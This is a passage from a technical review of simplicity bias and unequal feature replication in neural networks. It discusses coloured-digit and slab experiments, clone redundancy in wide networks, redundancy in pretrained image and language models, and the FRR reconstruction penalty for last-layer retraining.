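Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by replacing some of the coordinates in each test example with those of another example drawn at random. This keeps the values realistic but breaks their link with the label. They then scored how well the outputs ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the simple coordinate lowered the score to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex coordinates left it at 1 and hardly changed the outputs. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so the slabs were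 not too hard to learn.

The preference depends on how simple a feature is compared with the others. When the simplest coordinate had five bands and the others had seven, the networks relied only on the one with five. Adding complex features did not change this, and a network with 2,000 hidden units still used one simple coordinate and none of 249 complex ones. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit in stacked pictures of a digit and a vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

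Simplicity bias can also lower in-distribution accuracy. In another dataset, the simple coordinate was uninformative in 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%. The 7-slabs still predicted the labels perfectly. Six fully connected networks nevertheless relied on the simple coordinate and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Their training accuracy was 98.4% or higher, so they must have memorized many of the ambiguous training examples instead of using the slabs.

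Shah and colleagues also proved a result for a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units, trained on data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab and many noise coordinates. After a few steps of training, every unit has a weight of about $2/\sqrt k$ on the linear coordinate and, with $d$ inputs, a weight on the slab that is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. In effect, every unit is a copy of the simple feature, apart from differences in sign. Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires the simple feature to be strong, but this one holds even when the classes are much closer together on the linear coordinate than on the slab.

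Shah and colleagues did not count copies in their experiments, and their results are more extreme than unequal copying predicts. In the hypothetical layer with 462 colour units and 50 shape units, colour has 9.24 times the effective weight of shape. Giving a black bear the outline of a swan would lower the output from 10.24 to 8.24, about a fifth. Shah and colleagues saw no such change when they scrambled the complex features. In their experiments, these features either had almost no effective weight or were missing from the penultimate layer.

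### The coloured digits

Addepalli and colleagues used the digits 1 and 5 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, each 1 has a red background and each 5 a green one. Red backgrounds have a red value between 115 and 256 and a green value between 0 and 141, and green backgrounds have these ranges swapped. The two sets of colours overlap in a small region where both values lie between 115 and 141, and there the background gives no information about the digit. Colour is therefore slightly less reliable than shape, which always predicts the label, but it is the simpler feature.

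*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping* describes colour as weakly correlated with the label, but the overlap is tiny. If the colours are uniform within their ranges, it contains

$$\left(\frac{26}{141}\right)^2 \approx 3.4\%$$

of the images of each digit. A classifier that guesses on those and is right on the rest has an accuracy of 98.3%.

Addepalli and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network with 32 units in its penultimate layer and one output. They counted its colour units and shape units using their cut-off of 0.9, then tested it on new images of the same kind as the training images and on images with randomly coloured backgrounds.

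| Standard training on the coloured digits | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a correlation above 0.9 | 26 | 4 |
| Average correlation of these units with the output | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Accuracy was 99.9% in distribution and 59.1% on the random backgrounds. The correlation matrix of the 32 units had visible blocks. Many units in this network therefore carried nearly the same information, and far more of them tracked colour than shape.

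The network's in-distribution accuracy exceeded the maximum of about 98.3% that colour alone allows with uniform shades, so it must have used shape to classify most of the images with ambiguous backgrounds. Shape was present in the penultimate layer and had some influence on the output, consistent with the hypothesis.

The size of that influence is harder to reconcile with the theory. If colour and shape are independent and equally strong features, their correlations with the head's output have the same ratio as their effective weights, $W_{\text{colour}}$ and $W_{\text{shape}}$. A ratio of 26 to 4 would give correlations of 0.99 and 0.15, but the measured values of 0.81 and 0.61 suggest a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1. This estimate is rough because the squares of the two correlations add up to slightly more than 1, which is impossible if every colour unit is uncorrelated with every shape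 unit. Still, the preference for colour appears to be much weaker than would be expected from the unit counts. One likely reason is the overlap in colours, since such exceptions increase the weight of shape during training. A larger range in the shape units would have the same effect.

Accuracy on the random backgrounds does not measure how strongly the head favoured colour over shape. If every test background is clearly red or clearly green, with no link to the digit, the head gets half of the images wrong whenever colour outweighs shape, whether by 1.3 to 1 or by 6.5 to 1.

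### What the coloured-digit test leaves open

The 2022 preprint reports results for a single network, without repeated runs or a measure of spread. It states that the correlations with the output were measured on test images, but not which images were used for the counts of 26 and 4. The choice of images matters because colour and shape nearly coincide in training. With uniform shades, the difference between the red and green values correlates with the digit at about 0.89. A noise-free unit that combined the two features in almost any proportion would therefore pass both cut-offs on training images.

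The preprint also does not explain how a background colour, which consists of three numbers, became the single value needed for a correlation. It does not specify the random test colours either. If they included blue, some of the errors would come from colours absent from the training data.

A count of the units that track colour in the same network before training would be equally useful. A few random filters can pick up the colour of a large background, so some of the 26 units may have tracked colour from the start. In a related experiment with binary inputs in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a linear classifier decoded the easy feature from the penultimate layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

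Netrapalli describes the test differently in his slides, where he attributes the same counts and correlations to a three-layer network that distinguishes a red 0 from a yellow 1. This may be a simplification for a talk. Either way, the numbers come from one small network and one pair of features. Colour and shape also differ in more than simplicity, since the background fills most of the picture while the digit is a few thin strokes.

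### Digits and photographs in separate networks

For a harder test, Addepalli and colleagues extended the stacked images to ten classes. They paired each MNIST digit with photographs from its own CIFAR-10 class, so either half of the input is enough to determine the label. One ResNet-18 processes the digit and another processes the photograph. Each produces 512 units, and a single linear head receives all 1,024.

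After standard training, accuracy on matching pairs was 99.84%. To measure what the photographs contributed, the researchers replaced the 512 digit units with their average over all digits. Accuracy fell to 51.92%, compared with 97.44% when they did the same to the photograph units instead. They then fitted a new head to the frozen units using pairs in which the digits no longer matched the label. The table gives the accuracy from photographs alone, averaged over five runs.

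| Pairs used to train the two networks | Pairs used to fit the head | Accuracy from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Matching, trained with the networks | 51.9% |
| Matching | Matching, fitted again | 52.7% |
| Matching | Digits shuffled, fitted again | 65.1% |
| Digits shuffled | Digits shuffled, trained with the networks | 88.5% |

The bottom row shows the accuracy this architecture can reach from photographs when the digits are useless. Training on matching pairs lowers accuracy by 36.6 percentage points from that level. The new head recovers 13.2 of those points, a little over a third, and the other 23.4 are lost because the photograph network learned poorer features. Kirichenko and colleagues also had difficulty recovering the complex feature from similar stacked images when the simple feature always predicted the label in training and was far easier to learn.

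This experiment cannot show that simple features take up more units, because each half has 512 by design. Unequal copying could appear only as one half having fewer independent directions or a larger scale. For example, suppose all units have the same variance, but the digit units vary along 9 equally strong directions and the photograph units along 50. Each digit direction would then have the variance of about 57 units, compared with about 10 for each photograph direction. The preprint reports neither the number of directions nor the scale for either half.

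The 13-point gap is also only weak evidence that the digit half outweighs the photograph half. Averaging the digit units makes their contribution constant for each class, which hides any extra weight on the digits, much as setting colour to zero does in the toy distribution. If the head had given every photograph unit a tenth of its proper weight, accuracy from photographs would barely change, apart from the effect of those constants. The head must therefore have combined the photograph units badly. Copying within the photograph half might be the cause, if many of its units tracked simple properties such as overall colour. Alternatively, the digits may have reduced the training loss so quickly that the weights on the photograph units improved little.

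For the same reason, the 51.92% does not contradict Shah and colleagues, who reported that networks relied completely on the digits. They combined each digit with a photograph from an unrelated class, so the two features conflicted. A network could follow the digit whenever the features conflict and still classify half of the photographs correctly when the digit gives no information.

### Features that the network must report separately

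A network does not need the complex feature in any of these datasets. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann instead required networks to compute both an easy and a hard feature, each with its own output. The networks computed both accurately, but the easy feature still explained most of the variance in the penultimate layer.

The order in which features are learned and how often they occur both affect the gap in how much variance they explain. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In fully connected networks, more depth widened the gap between easy and hard features, while width had little effect.

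However, networks do not always favour simple features. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour explained the most variance in plain convolutional networks. Shape explained the most in ResNets, although these networks also learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When each image contained three objects and the questions were about how they were related, both types of network favoured colour and texture over shape, and the differences had almost vanished by the penultimate layer. Fully connected networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. The 26 colour units came from a small convolutional network, and these results give little reason to expect the same split in a ResNet.

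A follow-up experiment linked a feature's strength to its later use. The researchers trained new classifiers on the representations of networks that had already learned both features. The easy and hard features matched the new label equally often and independently of each other. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were poor predictors, but increasingly favoured the easy one as both became more reliable.

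This pattern fits the theory of the linear head. When the features are unreliable, the data largely determine the best weights. When they are almost perfect, many sets of weights fit the training data, and training tends to select one that gives the stronger feature more influence. The experiment is good evidence that an imbalance in the representation can affect which feature a classifier uses, but the imbalance was in variance, not specifically in the number of copies.

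### Failure without a spurious correlation

Accuracy can also fall after a shift when no unreliable feature predicted the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on inputs of the form

$$x = y\sum_{j\in\text{core}} z_j m_j + \sum_{j\in\text{background}} z_j m_j .$$

The $m_j$ are perpendicular directions, one for each feature, and the strengths $z_j$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The core features change sign with the label $y$, while the background features are independent of it. After the shift, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0. The core features do not change, so a classifier that used only them would lose no accuracy.

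The networks nevertheless learn the background features, because ReLU units respond unequally to the two classes. Suppose all the training photographs show animals in daylight, and a unit with a positive head weight is active only for bears. Each bear photograph increases the unit's weight on brightness. Swan photographs would decrease it by the same amount, but the unit is inactive for them, so their gradient is zero. In a linear network, every unit responds to both classes and the changes cancel. After training, the bear unit responds to a mixture of bear features and brightness. In the dark, its input can fall below zero, which switches the unit off even though the bear is still visible.

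Zhang and colleagues proved that networks of this kind become accurate in distribution and fail after the shift, even with weight decay. The mechanism does not depend on copying, since a network with one such unit for each class would have the same weakness as one with a thousand. The same mechanism could also have contributed to the errors on the coloured digits with random backgrounds, if those backgrounds included unfamiliar colours.

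An experiment with pretrained image networks suggests that larger models have the problem too. Zhang and colleagues trained randomly initialized student networks to reproduce the internal representations of teachers such as CLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of images and text. They then fitted linear classifiers to both. The students were about as accurate as the teachers in distribution. On shifted versions of ImageNet, however, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did worse on two other benchmarks. Spurious correlations in the teachers' representations should affect teachers and students about equally, so they don't seem to explain the whole difference. The experiment does not show that contamination caused it, but a classifier that relies on an overrepresented feature is not an obvious explanation either,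 since the students were trained to match the representation itself.

Shifts in simple features are not always the most harmful. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) reports experiments in which models lost less accuracy when the simpler of two features shifted. The experiments covered regression, robot arm control, and bird and face photographs. For faces, baldness was the simple feature and large lips the complex one. The paper's definition of simplicity is different, though. A feature counts as simpler if a model makes smaller errors on a task based on it. In the regression task, the model added a function of one input to a function of the other, so it needed both. In that case, a well-learned component may tolerate unusual inputs better. The replication hypothesis instead concerns cases in which one feature makes the other unnecessary.

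### The amount of data and the size of the network

Two studies from 2026 use training conditions to explain which feature a network relies on, without considering redundant copies. Marty and colleagues tested their compression theory on images of coloured digits with three cues for whether the digit was below or above 5: its shape, its colour and a small watermark at the edge of the image. They could set how reliable each cue was and how many watermark patterns there were.

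They estimated the length of each rule's description from how quickly a network learned it. They trained a network on data in which only one cue was informative and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network converged. A cue that takes few examples to learn has a short description. From these lengths, they predicted the amount of data at which networks would switch from one cue to another.

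The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and used shape for longer before switching to the watermarks when there were more watermark patterns to memorize. The theory predicts abrupt switches because it compares rules that each use a single cue, but the networks switched gradually and used a mixture of cues near the switching point.

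The same reasoning applies to the digits 1 and 5 in the test by Addepalli and colleagues. A rule based on colour alone needs one extra bit for each ambiguous image. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of these two digits, so the total is roughly 400 bits if the test used all of them. The theory then predicts a switch to shape if the rule for shape is less than 400 bits longer than the rule for colour. The network seems to have used colour for clear backgrounds and shape for ambiguous ones, like the mixtures that Marty and colleagues observed near a switching point. Copying could explain this, but the theory predicts a similar outcome without it.

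*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parity features, whose value depends on whether an unknown half of their bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Adding bits makes a feature harder to learn, and flipping some of the labels makes it less reliable, so difficulty and reliability can be varied separately. Fully connected networks became steadily better at learning complex features with more data. Transformers tolerated noisy labels better but had difficulty learning complex features even when these predicted the label perfectly.

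More data could reduce a Transformer's accuracy. With a fixed number of training steps, a larger set of unique examples slowed learning so much that the network ended with low accuracy on the training data too. In one comparison, Paren got worse results after doubling the width factor and the number of steps and using 240,000 examples instead of 8,000. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the data weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The comparison between the two architectures does not isolate the effect of architecture, because they also differed in regularization and size. At the same width factor, the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters.

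More data can favour a complex feature by making a simple rule too inaccurate, or work against it by leaving too few passes over each example. If units are counted after a fixed number of steps, a complex feature could appear to have few copies when the network has only begun to learn it. Experiments on copying therefore need to vary the amount of data and the length of training separately, and report whether the network has finished learning each feature.

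### Which claims the experiments can test

The table compares the designs with the three claims of the hypothesis.

| Experiment | Copies exist | Simple features get more copies | Unequal copies cause the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs and stacked images | Not measured | Not measured | Measures reliance, but not its cause |
| Coloured digits | Supported in one network | Supported for one pair of features | Not tested, since the number of copies did not vary |
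| Separate ResNets | Not measured | Excluded by equal numbers of units | Separates poor features from a poor head |
| Separate outputs for each feature | Measured mainly as variance | Often true of variance, reversed in some ResNets | Links strength to reliance |
| Feature contamination | Not measured | Not measured | Provides another cause |
| Compression and parity features | Not measured | Not measured | Provide other influences on the choice of feature |

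Existing datasets would allow a better test of the second claim. Researchers could train a network on the slab features of Shah and colleagues, using features with three, five and seven bands that have the same range and predict the label equally well. They could then count the copies of each feature on examples in which the features vary independently. Repeating this over many networks and comparing the counts with those from untrained networks would show whether features with more bands have fewer copies. Parity features also let researchers choose how difficult and how reliable each feature is.

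Testing the causal claim requires an experiment that sets the number of copies directly. A simple first experiment would remove 22 of the 26 colour units at random from the coloured-digit network, leaving four units for each feature, and refit the head. If accuracy on random backgrounds rose, the excess colour units would have contributed to the errors. However, removing them also reduces the total strength of colour. A second experiment would therefore multiply the four remaining colour units by $\sqrt{26/4}\approx2.55$, which restores that strength without restoring the number of units. If accuracy fell back to its earlier level, strength would be the cause, and the number of copies would matter only because more copies add strength.

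With the two separate ResNets, a researcher could also run the reverse test by adding copies. The head could receive nine copies of the digit units, either at full strength or divided by 3 to keep their total variance fixed. A third version could use a single set of digit units multiplied by 3. The table gives the factor by which each change should multiply the effective weight of the digits relative to the photographs after the first step from zero weights. The last column assumes an idealized form of Adam that changes every weight by the same amount.

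| Change to the digit units | Plain gradient descent | Idealized Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Nine copies at full strength | 9 | 9 |
| Nine copies, each divided by 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One copy multiplied by 3 | 9 | 3 |

Under plain gradient descent, the number of exact copies of a feature should have no effect if their total scale is fixed, even if the layers below continue to train, because the copies together receive and pass on the same gradient as a single unit. The number alone could therefore matter only with an optimizer such as Adam, a penalty other than squared weights, or copies that are not identical. Running the experiment with both plain gradient descent and Adam, and with copies that carry some independent noise, would show whether it matters under the conditions in which networks usually train. The test images should combine digits and photographs from different classes, because averaging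 out the digits would hide most of the tilt toward one feature.

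## What ordinary trained networks show

Researchers don't have a list of the features in an ordinary network, as they do for the coloured-digits network. Most studies of ordinary networks therefore measure the overall overlap between units and compare it with accuracy on new data of the same kind. They find a lot of redundancy but disagree about whether it is harmful.

### Redundancy as a sign of overfitting

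In 2019 the usual view was that similar units waste capacity. Ayinde and colleagues clustered units by the similarity of their input weights in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. The number of redundant units grew almost in proportion to layer width. Similarity also increased with depth. No pair of units had a similarity above 0.4 in networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, but many pairs reached 0.9 in networks with four such layers. Networks with ReLU or tanh units had less redundancy than those with sigmoid, ELU or SELU units. In deep sigmoid networks, Kaiming initialization gave the fewest redundant units.

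Ayinde and colleagues also trained four VGG image networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10 and suggested that redundancy is associated with poor generalization, but the evidence is weak. From VGG-13 to VGG-19, the share of redundant units rose from 12.9% to 60.3%, while test accuracy fell only from 93.65% to 93.24%. VGG-11 had the least redundancy but also the lowest accuracy, 92.09%. Differences in depth could explain the changes in both redundancy and accuracy.

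### Clones in wide networks

Doimo and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They kept a random group of units in the penultimate layer, removed the others, and measured the error on new images, leaving the head's weights for the remaining units unchanged. They tested 500 random groups of each size. Above a certain size, a group behaved like a complete network with that many units in its penultimate layer.

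| Task | Units in the layer | Smallest clone | Dimension of the layer's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit parity (odd or even) | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

Groups above these sizes classified almost all the training images correctly. A linear map could also reconstruct the rest of the layer nearly perfectly from such a group, and the small errors were almost uncorrelated. The 512 units of the CIFAR-10 network thus contain about five clones.

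The error on new images had a simple relation to the size $w$ of the group:

$$\text{error}(w) - \text{error}_\infty \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt w}.$$

Here $\text{error}_\infty$ is the error of an ensemble that averages the outputs of 20 of the widest networks. Quadrupling the number of units therefore halves the excess error. The error in an average of independent measurements falls at the same rate, and Doimo and colleagues conclude that a wide network averages over its clones. Extra units learn new features until the network reaches the critical width, after which they repeat features that the layer already has.

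Clones formed in two stages in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Until about epoch 160, the reconstruction errors became less correlated, and the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, the larger groups also reached zero training error, and the test error fell slightly. The test error stopped falling once the clones were complete.

Clones did not appear in every network. Without weight decay, the same wide ResNet had strongly correlated reconstruction errors throughout training, and the error of its groups did not follow the inverse square root. Stopping before the training error reached zero also prevented clones. On ImageNet, even a ResNet-50 with 8,192 penultimate units, four times the standard number, misclassified about 8% of its training images. It had no clones, and a random half of those units could not reconstruct the layer.

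The width of the earlier layers also matters. Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow ResNet, and its test error hardly changed. When they widened the earlier layers of a DenseNet and kept its last layer at 128 units, 16 random units were enough to fit the training data.

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis written in 2022, Doimo (2025) describes wide networks as learning redundant representations "instead of overfitting to spurious correlation". Here "spurious" refers to accidental patterns in the training sample, because the experiments measured error on new images from the training distribution. A background that appears with the same kind of bird in both training and test images would not count as spurious in this sense, so the claim does not directly contradict the replication hypothesis.

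### Redundancy in pretrained image networks

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found redundancy in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier trained for CIFAR-10 on a random 20% of the network's penultimate-layer units came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on all 2,048. The researchers also measured how many units they could discard at random and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

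| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16, a Transformer | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

This is consistent with the lack of clones on ImageNet. A clone has to reproduce the whole layer and work with the original head, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted a new head for each group, accepted some loss of accuracy, and mostly used tasks with far fewer classes than ImageNet. On the flower photographs, which have 102 classes, the ResNet-50 could lose only a fifth of its units.

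They also found a likely reason random groups work. Once a group contained more than about 20% of the layer's units, a classifier trained on its $k$ units was about as accurate as one trained on the layer's first $k$ principal components. Most of the useful variation therefore lies in relatively few directions, and almost any large group of units covers them. This pattern could come from copies of one feature or from units that each combine many features.

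Redundancy increased with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, and with pretraining on a larger image collection. It decreased in narrower layers, and a ResNet-50 with eight penultimate units needed about 90% of them. Dropout, at rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and DeCov, a penalty on correlations between units, had almost no effect, although both are meant to make units less dependent on one another.

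Removing units reduced accuracy much more for a few classes than for the others. One explanation is that fewer units encode the features that distinguish these classes. Another is that their images are close to a decision boundary, so they are the first to be misclassified when the layer becomes noisier.

### Redundancy in language models

In an early study of redundant units in Transformer language models, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues examined BERT and XLNet, two models that are now old. Each has 9,984 units over 13 layers. They clustered the units by the absolute correlation of their activations and kept one random unit from each cluster. Averaged over eleven language tasks, classifiers trained on the remaining units were as accurate as those trained on all the units, even with 85% of the units removed from BERT and 92% from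 XLNet.

Most of the removed units were not close copies. At the threshold used for these percentages, the average correlation between merged clusters could be as low as 0.3. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, about 95% of the clusters contained units from a single layer or from adjacent layers. Some overlap between adjacent layers is expected, because each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it.

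Dalvi and colleagues also compared tasks of different difficulty. In BERT, 290 well-chosen units were enough to label parts of speech, whereas dividing a sentence into phrases took 750. These are the smallest sets that suffice, so they leave out most of the extra copies, and a harder task can need more units because it needs more distinct features. The larger count for the harder task therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the replication hypothesis. The results by layer are closer to what the hypothesis predicts. For some word-level tasks, as many as 11 of BERT's layers were each nearly as good as all 13 together, but no single layer was enough to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

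Later work found that similar redundancy is common in larger models, though far from uniform. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the 352,256 feed-forward units of Llama2-7B by how well they indicate a language skill and divided the ranking into groups of 64. The groups' accuracy fell only gradually from best to worst, and even the worst did better than guessing. In other language models, *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that disabling a random 15% of the units barely affected performance in most cases, while disabling fewer than 2%, chosen because they worked together, clearly damaged it. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling just three units can ruin a model with billions of parameters.

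Redundancy can make tests that disable one unit at a time misleading. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Disabling it changed the model's predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. Removing the same distinction from the whole layer's output harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size.

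The most detailed example comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of units that repeatedly work together. One group of six units, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Shilov and colleagues removed all other units from these six layers, except four that matter for much of the model's text, and then tested every subset of the group. They measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities do not change.

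| Units of the "an" group kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest unit | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

No single unit is necessary, even though the strongest can produce most of the effect alone. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The units are in different layers, so they are not strictly copies, but their contributions add up in a similar way. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The grammatical rule seems simpler than copying a name and has more backup, as the replication hypothesis would predict. But two examples cannot establish a trend, and the rule may have more backup because it is needed more often.

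### Simple and complex features in an ImageNet network

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) compared the redundancy of individual features learned in ordinary training. They searched the 2,048-unit penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 10,000 directions whose non-negative combinations reproduce the layer's activations. They counted each direction, which can involve many units, as a feature.

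They call a feature simple if a linear map can already recover it from early layers. For a feature $z$ and a network with $n$ layers, the complexity is

$$K(z) = 1-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(z)\,R_\ell^2(z),$$

where $R_\ell^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that a linear map from layer $\ell$ predicts. Sky, grass and simple lines came out as simple, and whiskers and insect legs as complex.

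Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to the output, which is the feature's value times a weight summed over all the units in its direction. This summed weight is like the effective weight of colour in the toy layer. Importance had no clear relation to complexity after the first epoch, but by the end of training, simple features were generally more important. The most important 1% of features also became simpler during training, because earlier layers began to compute them. Complex features still mattered as a group, unlike the slabs that Shah and colleagues scrambled without effect. Accuracy fell noticeably as Fel and colleagues removed the complex features.

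Scale could explain part of the link between simplicity and importance. Because $K$ includes the variance, a feature that varies little gets a high complexity score, and it also tends to contribute little to the output. Fel and colleagues say the variance is typically close to 1, which would limit this effect, and scale alone would not easily explain why the link was missing after the first epoch. Frequency is another possible cause, since features that occur in many images are more important on average.

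Fel and colleagues measured redundancy in two ways in the paper's appendix, and the results differed. First, they hid 10%, 50% or 90% of the units at random and used CKA to measure how similar the remaining layer was to each feature. The similarity fell more for complex features, so they describe these features as less redundant. They also measured how evenly each feature's direction is spread over the units and found no clear relation with complexity.

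The first result is less direct evidence of the number of copies than it seems. Suppose we measure similarity using CKA with a linear kernel, as Nanda and colleagues did, and hide half of the units. If a single unit carries the feature, the similarity drops to zero in half of the draws. In the other half it rises, because the feature now makes up a larger part of a smaller layer. If a hundred units carry the feature, the similarity stays about the same in every draw. The average over many draws is nearly equal in the two cases, so it does little to distinguish them. The variation between draws would be more informative.

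Fel and colleagues also found that complex features change more when random noise is added to the image, so a fixed correlation cut-off is more likely to undercount their copies.

The directions found by such methods can also be redundant. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which also describe a network's activations as combinations of learned features. In the standard type, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features belonged to redundant pairs. For example, an autoencoder may split colour into several features that each respond to colour in a different context. Counting learned features therefore cannot replace counting the network's own units.

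### Even and uneven copying

If copies improve accuracy in wide networks, how could they also cause failures under a shift? A natural answer is that clones copy all features evenly and average out noise, while the replication hypothesis concerns uneven copying. The toy distribution makes it possible to check this answer. Suppose a layer consists of $k$ identical sets of units, each with $r$ colour units for every shape unit, and every unit has private noise of variance $\tau^2$. With equal head weights, the output divided by the number of shape units is

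$$r\,(y+n_1) + (y+n_2) + e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e)=\frac{(r+1)\,\tau^2}{\text{number of shape units}}.$$

Widening the layer adds sets and reduces the standard deviation of the private noise $e$ in proportion to the inverse square root of the width, but it does not change the ratio $r$. A wider layer can therefore be more accurate on the training distribution while favouring colour just as strongly. Repeating the hypothetical mixture of 462 colour units and 50 shape units any number of times would still leave accuracy near 60.8% when colour is unrelated to the label.

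Clones can therefore be beneficial even if uneven copying is harmful, but their presence is not evidence that copying is even. A random group of 50 units from the hypothetical layer would have no shape units only about 0.4% of the time. Nearly every group would contain both features, in roughly the same lopsided proportion as the full layer, and could be mistaken for a clone.

If a network has clones, a feature it needs to fit its training data cannot be very rare among its units. Suppose only 10 of 512 units carry such a feature. A random group of 100 units misses all 10 about 11% of the time, which would noticeably lower the average training accuracy if many images depended on the feature. If 20 units carry it, the chance is about 1%. Groups of 100 units fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, so a widely needed feature with units of its own probably has around 20 or more. This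 minimum does not apply to shape in the swans and bears example, because the network does not need shape in training.

None of the studies settles whether real networks copy features unevenly enough to lose accuracy under a shift.

| Study | Copies counted for each feature | Accuracy under a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ayinde and colleagues | No, only similar input weights | No |
| Doimo and colleagues | No, only groups that reproduce the layer | No |
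| Nanda and colleagues | No, only accuracy with fewer units | Briefly, on ImageNetV2 |
| Dalvi and colleagues | No, only units needed for each task | No |
| Shilov and colleagues | Backup units for a few behaviours | No |
| Fel and colleagues | Indirectly, with conflicting results | No |

ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet on which networks are usually less accurate. Nanda and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between the two test sets stayed about the same as they removed random units. The replication hypothesis also predicts a stable gap, because random removal leaves the proportions of the features nearly unchanged. A stable gap would count against the hypothesis only if they had removed mainly the units of the overrepresented features. ImageNetV2 is also a weak test of reliance on shortcuts, because it was not designed to break the link between any particular feature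 and the label.

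## Changing only the last layer: feature reconstruction and retraining

A new linear head cannot remove copies from the layer below, but it can stop giving them extra weight. If unequal copying causes errors under a shift, a head that does not weight a feature by its number of copies should make fewer errors. Addepalli and colleagues designed the FRR penalty for this purpose, and it needs only the original training data. Last-layer retraining, the more common approach, refits an ordinary head on held-out data, usually data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

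### The reconstruction penalty

The head turns $m$ unit values into $k$ outputs, and $k$ is usually much smaller than $m$. FRR adds a *decoder* $T_\phi$, a second function with its own weights $\phi$, which maps the outputs back to the units. With $W$ for the weights of the head, the penalty on an example $x$ is the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal L_{\text{FRR}}(x) = \big\|\,u(x) - T_\phi\big(W^\top u(x)\big)\big\|.$$

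In the simplest case, the decoder multiplies the outputs by an $m\times k$ matrix. The norm is either the largest error of any unit ($\ell_\infty$) or the sum of the absolute errors of all units ($\ell_1$).

The toy layer with three colour units and one shape unit shows why this could help. If the output depends on colour alone, the decoder can recover all three colour units from it but cannot fully recover the shape unit. To reduce the largest error, the head has to include some information about shape in the output, however many copies of colour the layer has.

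The penalty works only if colour does not fully determine shape. If every bear in the training data had the same blackness and the same outline, a decoder could recover the shape unit from an output based on colour alone. Netrapalli's slides, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, therefore list two requirements for FRR: fairly diverse features in the layer, and some variation between the core and spurious features within a class.

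### Two stages and a frozen head

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* applies the penalty after standard training, in two stages.

1. *Head only (FRR-L).* Training freezes all the layers below the head. It then fits the head and the decoder together, minimizing the cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty.
2. *Everything below the head (FRR-FLFT).* Training now freezes the head and the decoder, and adjusts the lower layers to minimize the same kind of sum.

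Freezing the head in the second stage is meant to prevent a trivial solution. If all the weights could change, the lower layers could make every unit encode colour. A single output would then be enough to reconstruct the whole layer, and the penalty would be zero. Applying FRR to the whole network at once can therefore encourage the replication it is supposed to counteract.

A frozen head makes this outcome less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose the first stage produces a head that computes $x_1+x_2$ from six units, five encoding colour $x_1$ and one encoding shape $x_2$, and a decoder that reconstructs every unit as half the output. The lower layers could then replace shape with colour in the sixth unit. The output would be $2x_1$, the decoder would reconstruct every unit as $x_1$, and both classification and reconstruction would be perfect. Whether training leads to this change depends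 on the starting point and on how easily the lower layers can make it.

The second stage also has a side effect on redundancy. With a linear decoder, the penalty is zero only if

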